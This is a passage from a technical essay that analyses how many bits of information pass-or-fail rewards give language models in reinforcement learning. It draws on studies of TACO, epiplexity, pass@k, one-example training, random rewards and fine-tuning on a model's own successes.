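q = α × 2^(−entropy),

where the entropy, in bits, is that of the model's probabilities for the next token, and α is 0.01. A token with a probability p above q keeps its full credit. Below q, the training program multiplies the credit by

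1 − λ(1 − p/q), with λ = 0.9,

so that even the least likely token keeps a tenth. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1%. If the model was nearly certain of something else, with an entropy of 0.1 bits, the token keeps about a fifth of its credit. If the model was unsure, with an entropy of 5 bits, the token keeps all of it, since in that case a rare token is more likely to be useful exploration. Blame in failed attempts stays as it was.

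The table shows average percent accuracy over six mathematics and two science benchmarks, with three runs of each method. TACO builds on GRPO.

| Model | GRPO | Best rival method | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.63 | 29.62 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.55 | 41.65 | 43.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.09 | 44.90 | 46.30 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 43.96 | – | 46.59 |

TACO's gains over GRPO, between 2.2 and 3.2 points, are several times the spread between runs. The most informative control reduced the credit of the same number of tokens by the same amount, but picked the tokens at random. On the smallest model it scored 27.0, against 31.7 for TACO in the same comparison, so the choice of tokens matters. *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced* (2026), the first version of the paper, reports that the method reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of the tokens in successful attempts. When Lou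 and colleagues doubled the length of training on the two smaller models, GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising. These results come from models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, and they have not yet tried code or tool use.

TACO gets more out of the same verdicts, which partly supports the critics, because it shows that a trajectory contains something a uniform update ignores. But what the update ignores is not new information about the task. The engineer could calculate all of TACO's weights without the checker, because they come from the model's own probabilities, which come largely from pretraining.

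### Computation without new information

An engineer training a program to play Go needs no outside information, because the program can apply the rules to determine who won each game. The rules also determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out without playing. In Shannon's terms, a game of self-play therefore provides zero bits about how to play Go, less than the one bit the count allows. Yet self-play has produced players far stronger than any human. The same difficulty arises in mathematics, where the axioms already settle whether 41 is the right answer. The one-bit limit makes sense only for a learner that cannot work out the answer by computation alone.

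A reader of Patel's essay objected that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned by imitating a stronger version of itself that used search, and so received hundreds of bits per game. That describes AlphaGo Zero (2017), not the original AlphaGo (2016). DeepMind first trained the original's policy network, which proposes moves, to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved the network with a policy gradient over about 1.3 million games between the network and its earlier versions, with the win or loss at the end of each game as the reward. The improved network beat the imitation-only version in more than 80% of their games. The 1.3 million training games supplied about 1.3 million bits of reward at most, close to the 1.4 million that the group bound allows for R1-Zero.

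AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's move probabilities and who eventually won. A position has at most 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). If the network gives them all equal probability, a search that settles on one move carries log₂ 362 = 8.5 bits, so a game of 200 moves could carry up to 1,700. The figure shrinks as the network's predictions get closer to the search's results, but the reader's "hundreds of bits" is reasonable for AlphaGo Zero. None of these bits come from outside the system, since the search is computed from the network and the rules.

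Shannon's measure does not count this kind of work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human data on games whose rules fit in a small program, yet it ended up with megabytes of learned weights. The paper traces the paradox to Shannon's assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure for observers with limited computing power.

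Take some data X and a time limit T. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps, find the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a limited observer can extract from it. The value of the second term at P* is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and high entropy, while a string of alternating zeros and ones has very little of either.

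With this measure, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the string still has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but it has nearly a million for an efficient observer without the seed. All of that is noise, however, with nothing in it to learn.

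Their experiment used cellular automata, which here are rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule repeatedly updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule. Rule 15 gives a simple repeating pattern, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. The models made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased, which is the sign of high epiplexity. The three rules are almost identical as programs and take the same number of steps to run, so one cannot tell from the amount of computation whether its output is worth learning from.

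This limits the argument that sampling must be informative because it is computation. A model that trains on its own attempts already has the program that generated them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues saw something similar with Rule 54. Beyond a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the steps one by one suddenly did better than models that predicted the last row directly, probably because it had found the simple rule, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. A language model has the program for its own samples from the start. Its excess loss on them averages zero, which is the same fact as v averaging zero, so it has nothing to learn from predicting them.

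The model lacks the results of calculations too long for it to do in one step, including which of its attempts succeed. AlphaGo Zero's search supplied such results at every move. Reinforcement learning on language models usually supplies only one, at the end of the episode, and trains the model to repeat the long calculation rather than reach its result directly.

The argument from computation therefore changes what the number of bits means, but it does not raise the number that reach a model from outside. An engineer could rebuild R1-Zero exactly from its starting weights, the questions, the training code, the random seeds and a list of verdicts. The list would be at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, but the engineer would have to repeat the whole training run. A model could learn a great deal from a short list of verdicts if most of what it learns comes from the computation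 done during training.

Epiplexity may eventually allow a better comparison. It would lower the figure for pretraining too, since Finzi and colleagues estimate that structure is only a tiny fraction of the total information in web text. But their main experiments cover automata, human chess games, text, images and video, and give no figure for a model's own rollouts.

### Text the model did not write

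So far the engineer has been able to regenerate every token. To do that in an agent task, the engineer needs a copy of every outside reply as well as the verdict. The trajectory then no longer meets the one-bit bound's requirement that it be independent of the hidden answer.

The bound is easy to repair. Let S now stand for the unknown facts about the task. The model writes a₁, receives the observation o₁, writes a₂, and so on, and hₜ is everything in the trajectory before aₜ. The model chooses aₜ from hₜ and random numbers alone, so its own tokens add nothing about S. The observations can. The information in the trajectory is their sum,

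I(τ; S) = Σₜ I(oₜ; S | hₜ, aₜ),

and the bound on the update g becomes

I(g; S) ≤ Σₜ I(oₜ; S | hₜ, aₜ) + H(r | τ).

The last term was already in the count, and for a pass-or-fail verdict it is still at most one bit. The new term can grow beyond one bit with each reply, until the agent has learned everything there is to know about the task.

The difference can be large in programming. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that a failing verdict does not reveal where a program went wrong or why, while a compiler's type error identifies the line and the mismatch. If a program has 200 lines, each equally likely to contain the fault, the line number alone carries 7.6 bits. If a test prints the expected value, and that value was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 999, the message carries about 10 bits and reveals the answer. The final verdict may then add almost no information,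 because anyone who has read the trajectory can predict it.

Zhao uses this contrast to explain why models have learned to program more reliably from supervised training than from reinforcement learning. The contrast applies less well to an agent that can run the compiler during an episode, because its trajectory then includes the detailed errors.

Whether they do much for the update is another matter. Training programs for agents usually leave observations out of the loss, so the model does not learn to predict what the compiler will print. Only the model's own tokens contribute:

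g = A × Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | hₜ).

The observations still shape the update, because they are part of hₜ for every later token. They influence what the model writes next and whether the attempt passes.

Suppose an agent calls a function that pauses a program, looks up the documentation, finds that the function counts in seconds and not milliseconds, corrects its call and passes the tests. The update mainly strengthens the habit of looking things up and acting on them. It probably does little to help the model remember the unit next time, because once the documentation is in the text, the model is nearly certain to copy the right unit from it, and the gradient for a nearly certain token is close to zero. The habit may well be the more useful thing to learn. If every attempt in the group fails, whatever the tools printed has no effect on the model.

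If the observations were added to the loss, each token of a tool's reply would give a correction of the same kind as in pretraining. Schulman and his colleagues left this possibility open when they restricted their bound to policy gradients. Much of a tool's output would be file paths, hashes and randomly generated keys, which Finzi and colleagues give as examples of data with almost nothing to learn. But even if only 1% of the surprisal were learnable, long replies would contain far more learnable bits than the verdict, as pretraining text does.

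The objection holds for long agent tasks, where Ord's gap is widest, because those episodes include text from outside the model. His figure of less than 1 bit per million tokens limits only the information in the reward, and the outside text can add more. The figure may still be a fair estimate of how much training learns from an episode today, if most of that text goes unused. The one-bit limit does hold for a mathematics problem that a model solves without tools, where Ord's factor is 30,000.

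## Can a few bits select behaviour the model already has?

Even if the count is right and a mathematics problem gives a model at most one bit, that bit may change the model's behaviour a lot if pretraining has already taught it the methods it needs. A base model has read many solutions, good and bad, and can imitate all of them. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the model almost always choose a method it used to choose only occasionally, rather than teaching it how to solve equations. Choosing among existing methods takes far fewer bits than describing a new one.

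### The cost of a selection

If a model has twenty equally likely ways of starting a certain kind of problem and only one works, identifying that one takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. In general, making a behaviour of prior probability p reliable takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same figure for a whole model. Take the base model, delete every attempt that would fail, and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. If the pass rate was p, each surviving attempt becomes 1/p times as likely. The distance between two models here is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) over the new model's attempts. Of all the models that always pass, the rescaled one is closest to the base model, at a distance of exactly log₂(1/p) bits. Raising the pass rate only as far as μ costs less:

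μ log₂(μ/p) + (1−μ) log₂((1−μ)/(1−p)).

Raising the pass rate from 5% to 50% takes 1.2 bits, to 90% takes 3.4 bits and to 100% takes 4.3 bits. These figures measure how far the model's behaviour has to move. They equal the amount of feedback a learner needs only if its uncertainty about what works matches how often the model tries each option, as in the example of the twenty starts. Otherwise they are a rough guide to that amount.

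An episode delivers at most H(p) bits, the entropy of its verdict, so dividing the first quantity by the second gives a rough minimum number of episodes:

| Prior probability of the behaviour | Bits needed | Most bits per episode | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.29 | 15 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 0.000021 | 930,000 |

From the first row to the last, the bits needed rise less than fivefold, while the episodes rise about 60,000-fold. The number of episodes is always a little under 1/p, the average wait for a first success. So a behaviour with a prior of one in a million needs only 20 bits, but collecting them takes about a million episodes.

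The episode counts are approximate in both directions. The yield per episode rises as the model improves, and a learner that never repeated a failed start would find the right one of twenty in about ten tries. A policy gradient is much less economical, because it takes small steps and often credits the wrong tokens. It also moves slowly when a behaviour is rare. If using the behaviour raises the pass rate by Δ, the average push on the model's log-odds of using it is

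p(1−p)Δ,

which is 0.25Δ when p is one half, 0.05Δ when p is 5% and a millionth of Δ when p is one in a million.

This explains both facts that seemed to conflict. Ten training steps of R1-Zero's size contain 5,120 episodes, or 320 questions with 16 attempts each. If a useful behaviour has a prior probability of 5% per attempt, it will appear at least once in more than half of the groups of 16. At no more than 0.29 bits per episode, the verdicts carry at most about 1,500 bits in total, and selecting the behaviour takes only 4.3 bits. If the prior is one in a million, the chance that the behaviour appears at all in those ten steps is about 1 in 200.

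### One habit, many problems

If a single habit, such as checking an answer by substituting it back into the equation, helps with all 10,000 problems in a training set, the model has to learn it only once, because largely the same parameters control it on every problem. Learning the habit would take 4.3 bits, whereas learning a separate 4.3-bit lesson for each problem would take 43,000.

Evidence for a habit shared across problems also adds up across them. Say the model checks its answer in 5% of attempts, and checking raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 500 attempts. Each attempt can be at a different problem, and R1-Zero made 512 attempts in a single training step.

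By contrast, each unrelated fact needs its own bits, because knowing one secret number doesn't help predict the next. That fits with GRPO storing none of the planted secrets, while training only 13 parameters was enough to raise a model's scores in mathematics.

### How far the base model already reaches

If reinforcement learning mostly selects behaviour the model already has, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model when it gets many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A solution with a probability of 1 in 256 has a 63% chance of turning up in 256 attempts, so pass@256 is roughly the share of problems with a solution within 8 bits of the model's current behaviour.

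They compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one controlled run they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
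|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy more than doubled on both benchmarks, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed about the same and then shrank. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of recent programming problems, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had not solved.

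This is close to what the selection argument predicts, but it doesn't make the training gains trivial. A base model that needs 256 attempts also needs someone with the answer key to pick out the right one, and a user without the key gets one attempt. Training also left much of the selection undone. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH stayed more than 40 points below what the base model achieved in 256 attempts.

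With enough attempts, a model can guess a short numerical answer, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Among the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution, which is reassuring but a very small sample. The researchers used only two AIME problems to check whether the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions. They also left open whether a model trained at much larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

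Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, fits the information argument well. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Those solutions contain far more bits than the pass-or-fail verdicts used in reinforcement learning, and they can include methods the smaller model would hardly ever have tried.

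Selection as Dymetman defines it would not shrink the range of problems the model can solve, because the rescaled model keeps all the right answers in their original proportions. He explains the shrinkage with an example of five possible outputs, three of which are right, with base probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. Deleting the two wrong outputs takes 1 bit and putting all the probability on the first right output takes 3.3 bits, but both resulting models always pass, so they earn the same reward. A penalty for distance from the base model favours the first model in principle. But he argues that a language model can often learn to repeat one right answer more easily than to reproduce the whole distribution of right answers, and in his small simulation, training ended with the model repeating one answer. He presents this as a qualitative prediction about real models, not a theorem.

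### A run with one training example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. They filled the training batch with copies of it, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the larger set.

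One of the training examples allows an unusually tight count of the bits. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the accepted answer is 12.8. Before training, 6.3% of the model's attempts ended in 12.8, so the surprisal of that answer is about 4 bits. Every verdict in the run depends on this one answer, and a learner that knows it can predict all later verdicts, so the verdicts together cannot provide more information than the answer itself, however many attempts the model makes. Yet training on this problem alone raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.0%. The model had nearly mastered the problem before step 100, and almost every verdict after that was a predictable pass, but its average score on the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540.

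Four bits did not teach this model algebra, so the ability must have come from pretraining. It is less clear that the four bits selected that ability. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different answers marked as correct and with parts of the training objective removed, including an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to vary its choice of next token.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 accuracy |
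|---|---|
| No training signal | 39.8% |
| Accepted answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Accepted answer 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4% |
| Accepted answer 4, which is wrong | 57.0% |
| Accepted answer 929725, which the model never gives | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |

When the reward checks for an answer the model never gives, every advantage is zero and only the other terms affect training, so it makes sense that this run ended close to the one with no reward. Rewarding the right answer instead added about 10 points. The gains from the reward and the other terms overlap, however, since the run with the reward but no entropy bonus reached 71.8%.

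Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains to fixing the form of the model's answers, whether it trained on a single example or the full training set. In one case they show, the untrained model copied out the question, wrote "Highlight" over and over and never gave an answer. Every problem requires a final answer, so giving one is the kind of behaviour a few bits can select. A better prompt may also bring it out without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt before anyone credits it with better reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained far less. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on one example, and to 43.2% after training on the set of 1,209.

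### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed all information from the reward by assigning it at random. They report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so counting one bit per episode gives a run with random rewards the maximum score. But the coin's mutual information with the right answer is zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple argument. If we keep the same random numbers and replace the checker with any other, even one that accepts only wrong answers, every attempt, reward and update stays the same, because no step of the training uses the checker.

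The result therefore doesn't break the one-bit limit, but it shows more clearly than anything else in this debate that a model can improve without informative feedback, since its test score rose by 21 points in a run whose reward carried no information about correctness. The result also weakens a common argument against counting bits, that rapid gains prove a few bits of reward are very powerful. If an uninformative reward produces most of the gain, the correct reward can be credited with only the rest, here about 8 points.

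Random rewards should average out to no change under a plain policy gradient, so something else must be changing the model. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They show that clipping can amplify behaviours that pretraining made likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and that stronger models are harmed less by rewards for wrong answers because they give fewer of them.

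Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, released after Qwen's training, neither model reproduced any of the problems this way. They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) is an attempt to locate the layers in which such training switches a model over to memorised answers.

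Contamination explains much of the Qwen result, but it probably doesn't explain all gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues found such gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, which the model cannot have memorised. They used two published snapshots of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a further stage of training on a smaller, curated mixture of text that includes material close to the target tasks.

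Both snapshots trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

| Source of the attempts | Snapshot in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
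| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The data and the rewards were the same within each pair, so the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that the starting model determines much of what training can bring out. The averages are a fairer measure than the best runs, because picking the best of 16 runs requires the answer key and can supply up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The effect is also erratic. Across twelve snapshots from mid-training, the average change in accuracy from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

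In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* reviewed the rival explanations and called the question open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. That leaves little reason to treat a 21-point gain as typical.

### Where selection stops working

Patel replies that the selection argument proves his point, because selection works only when the model already passes at an appreciable rate. If it passes one time in a million, selecting the behaviour takes only about 20 bits, but finding a single pass takes about a million episodes, which is too many to run.

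Snapshots of OLMo-2 from different points in pretraining illustrate the condition that the model must already have the behaviour. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, Mao and colleagues' reinforcement learning with correct rewards added 0.4 points on the arithmetic problems. After 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of them before reinforcement learning, but the same procedure added 79.5 points on average. By the selection arithmetic, selecting a behaviour with a prior of 2.5% takes 5.3 bits, or about 30 episodes. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on single examples. Twelve of the examples they tried raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points, while a problem that the model almost never solved raised it by 9.

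A pass rate above some threshold is not enough for training to succeed, though. Two OLMo-2 snapshots both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, so a verdict carried the same 0.22 bits for each. Yet in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The weaker snapshot may have passed mostly by lucky guesses, which earn the same reward as a sound method but give training nothing to strengthen. Mao and colleagues think the stronger one already had the relevant knowledge but did not yet use it reliably.

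The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts Patel's condition and uses it to explain why companies now put so much effort into mid-training. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a model working through a long task with tools, so a base model seldom does it well. Mid-training on similar material raises the pass rate, which makes verdicts informative. It also leaves fewer bits for reinforcement learning to supply. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 5% takes 15.6 bits. Reinforcement learning would need nearly a million episodes to supply them, but a few sentences of relevant text can contain that much information. Mao and colleagues raised the starting accuracy from 2.5% to 13.5% with 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% of the amount the model had already been trained on.

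The selection argument and Patel's rebuttal are more compatible than either side suggests. Pretraining and mid-training supply most of the bits, and reinforcement learning supplies the last few, at a stage when they are easy to collect. Patel is right that reinforcement learning could not do the whole job, but that does not make it inefficient at the part companies give it.

### Reaching behaviour in stages

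The remaining dispute is whether reinforcement learning can ever produce something that the base model would practically never do. The selection arithmetic allows it if training proceeds in stages. Suppose a hard task requires three habits at once, and the base model shows each one independently 1% of the time. It then succeeds once in a million attempts, and has only a 0.03% chance of solving the task within 256 attempts. Rewarding only the finished task would take about 930,000 episodes. If easier tasks each need just one of the habits, training can select the habits one at a time, at about 82 episodes each, or roughly 250 in all. Selection takes 20 bits in total either way. The result would count as a new ability under the pass@256 test, even though each of its parts was already in the base model.

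Self-play in Go gets a similar effect without a designed sequence of tasks, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half at every level of skill. For language models, someone usually has to supply a curriculum, an ordering of the training tasks that keeps them within the model's growing ability. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which ends with "Beyond the Base Model", turns Yue and colleagues' question into a statement. Researchers at Nvidia made a related case in 2025 for prolonged training, under the name ProRL. By this arithmetic, more episodes alone would not be enough for a one-in-a-million task, but long training helps if success on easier problems raises the odds on harder ones.

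Mao and colleagues offer a small example of learning to combine pieces. They gave OLMo-2 questions about invented facts, some of which required linking two facts. After training with correct rewards, a snapshot from early in pretraining, at 462 billion tokens, reached 97.5% on these questions but only 8.5% on the arithmetic problems. The model had a one-in-four chance of guessing a fact question right, and a verdict at that pass rate carries 0.81 bits, so these questions gave it plenty of feedback from the start.

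Yue and colleagues tested the open models and training recipes of early 2025, on tasks with one answer and one verdict per attempt. They suggested that better exploration, or tasks in which the model can act, see the result and try again, might take a trained model beyond what its base model can do. The arithmetic above implies that such training would need, at every stage, tasks that the current model passes often enough to learn from. If nobody can construct the easier versions, a behaviour with a prior of one in a million would still take about a million episodes to appear.

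## Is a bit of reward worth more than a bit of text?

Many defenders of reinforcement learning accept the count of bits but argue that a bit about whether the model succeeded is more useful to it than a bit about which word came next on a web page. Patel agrees with much of this. He writes that pretraining teaches a model what internet text looks like, which is only indirectly relevant to doing useful work. Even when the text contains instructions for a task, it lacks the record of thinking that would teach the model to correct its own mistakes or use its uneven, non-human mix of skills.

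The claim needs a definition before anyone can test it. Let the *worth* of a bit be the improvement in a chosen task that one more bit brings to a given model. Reinforcement learning then gives more improvement for the same computation when

worth of a reward bit / worth of a text bit > (text bits per token / reward bits per token) × (cost of an episode token / cost of a text token).

### The break-even value

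By Ord's figures, text supplies about 3 bits per token, and a pass-or-fail episode of 10,000 tokens supplies at most 1 bit. If a token takes the same compute in reinforcement learning as in training on text, a bit of reward has to be worth 30,000 bits of text for the two methods to be equally efficient. For an agent task of a million tokens, it has to be worth 3 million.

Those are the lowest possible values, because they assume a pass rate of one half. At a pass rate of 10%, a verdict carries 0.47 bits, so the break-even value for the shorter episode rises to about 64,000. At 1%, it rises to about 370,000.

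Ord's Oxford Martin AIGI essay gives a reason to take a ratio of 30,000 seriously, even though it sounds absurd. He writes that for every subject the trainers had in mind, pretraining covered thousands of others, such as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics. If a trainer cares only about mathematics, and one bit of text in 3,000 concerns it, the choice of subject accounts for a factor of 3,000 and leaves only a factor of 10 to explain.

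This discount depends on what the trainer wants. A company selling a general assistant also wants the model to know about the Ming dynasty, so those bits aren't wasted. A trainer who wants only mathematics can use mathematical text, as companies do in mid-training, which removes most of the factor of 3,000.

### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, the writer who first accepted Ord's reasoning and then wondered why reinforcement learning worked so well, made a fuller case in July 2026. It has five steps:

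1. The count is right. For the same computation, pretraining offers a model vastly more bits.
2. Reinforcement learning is nevertheless fast. Strong gains can appear within ten training steps, and a few hundred to a few thousand steps can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection. Ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing.
3. The training data cannot explain this. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts gives a correction on every token, as pretraining does, yet it works less well than a policy gradient.
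4. The objective is the only difference left. The reward measures the wanted outcome itself (Millidge sets badly designed rewards aside), while next-token prediction concerns that outcome only incidentally.
5. From the task's point of view, most of the gradient from text is therefore noise, and it drowns the useful part.

He also offers an explanation for why the gains come so suddenly. Late in pretraining, the useful signal in each update is so weak relative to the noise that the model wanders at roughly the same loss instead of improving. Lowering the learning rate averages out some of the noise, so the loss drops quickly and then levels off again. Reinforcement learning also improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but for one kind of task, so that task improves sharply while the others stay the same or get slightly worse.

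Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning could not teach a model a language from scratch, and that it works only when the change it has to make is small. He doesn't claim that a few valuable bits can replace many less valuable ones.

His argument is weakest in what it counts as noise. The noise from arbitrary wording averages out over a large batch. Gradients from text about other subjects remain, but they do harm only if they pull the same parameters in conflicting directions, and he doesn't measure how often that happens. Reward updates are noisy too, as he concedes in a footnote. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes checks its answers, the benefit took about 500 attempts to reach two standard errors, so in a single attempt the signal is less than a tenth of the noise.

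### Training on the model's own successes

The argument depends mostly on the comparison in step 3, which is supposed to isolate the effect of the objective. But the model wrote the attempts itself, so both methods get outside information only from the verdicts, and step 3 does not compare bits of text with bits of reward.

Policy gradients and supervised fine-tuning on successes also start out with the same objective. Without a baseline, a policy gradient's update is v, the summed gradient along the trajectory, after a pass and zero after a failure, which is exactly supervised fine-tuning on the successes. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because v averages zero over the model's own attempts. So as long as the attempts are sampled from the current model, fine-tuning on successes pushes it towards a higher pass rate just as a policy gradient does.

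*RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly argues that, with pass-or-fail rewards and equal credit for every token, GRPO reduces to supervised learning with positive weights on correct attempts and negative weights on incorrect ones.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) works out a small case exactly, in which a model learns to multiply a string of +1s and −1s. The training text mixes short answers, which state only the product, with long answers that work through the string. After next-token training, the model's short answers are right about half the time. When the model first trains on its own successes, the reinforcement learning objective equals next-token prediction on the same mixture with a different share of long answers. Suppose the long answers are always right and the reward checks only the final product. Keeping only the successes then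 removes half of the short answers and none of the long ones, which doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. A 10% share of long answers grows to 18%, then 31%, then 47%.

The noise does differ. The squared weight on v averages p with a baseline of zero, where p is the pass rate, and p(1 − p) with a baseline of p. If v has about the same size in passes and failures, ignoring the failures therefore multiplies the variance of the update by 1/(1 − p). That adds only 11% at a pass rate of 10%, but makes the variance ten times as large at 90%. Fine-tuning on successes should thus work about as well as using the baseline early in training, when the pass rate is low, and worse later.

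Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They tested RAFT, which has the current model attempt a batch of questions, fine-tunes it on the correct attempts, and repeats. Their version, RAFT++, also corrects for slight changes in the model since it wrote each attempt, and limits the size of each update. In each iteration, the model made 4 attempts at each of 1,024 questions, drawn from a set of about 860,000. The table gives average percent accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

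| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | successes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce, a plain policy gradient | successes and failures | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO, an older policy gradient | successes and failures | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | successes and failures | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model. It learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to training only on successes, which soon leads a model to stop trying different approaches. They also found that Reinforce trailed GRPO mainly because, unlike GRPO, it trained on questions where every attempt had failed.

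*Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives similar evidence for tasks the model already does fairly well. On mathematics, learning only from successes gave Qwen2.5-7B about 95% of the improvement it got from DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and learning only from failures gave about as much. On logic puzzles, where the model started out weak, learning from successes consistently worked better than learning from failures.

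*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to fine-tuning on successes. The researchers trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school problems. Their RAFT kept only the best of eight attempts at each problem. On five English mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% before training, 36.0% with RAFT and 37.3% with GRPO. A 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 19.8% to 8.7% with RAFT but rose to 25.6% with GRPO. They conclude that negative feedback is essential, though a plain policy gradient on the raw reward also did worse than RAFT on the larger of these two models, at 30.9%.

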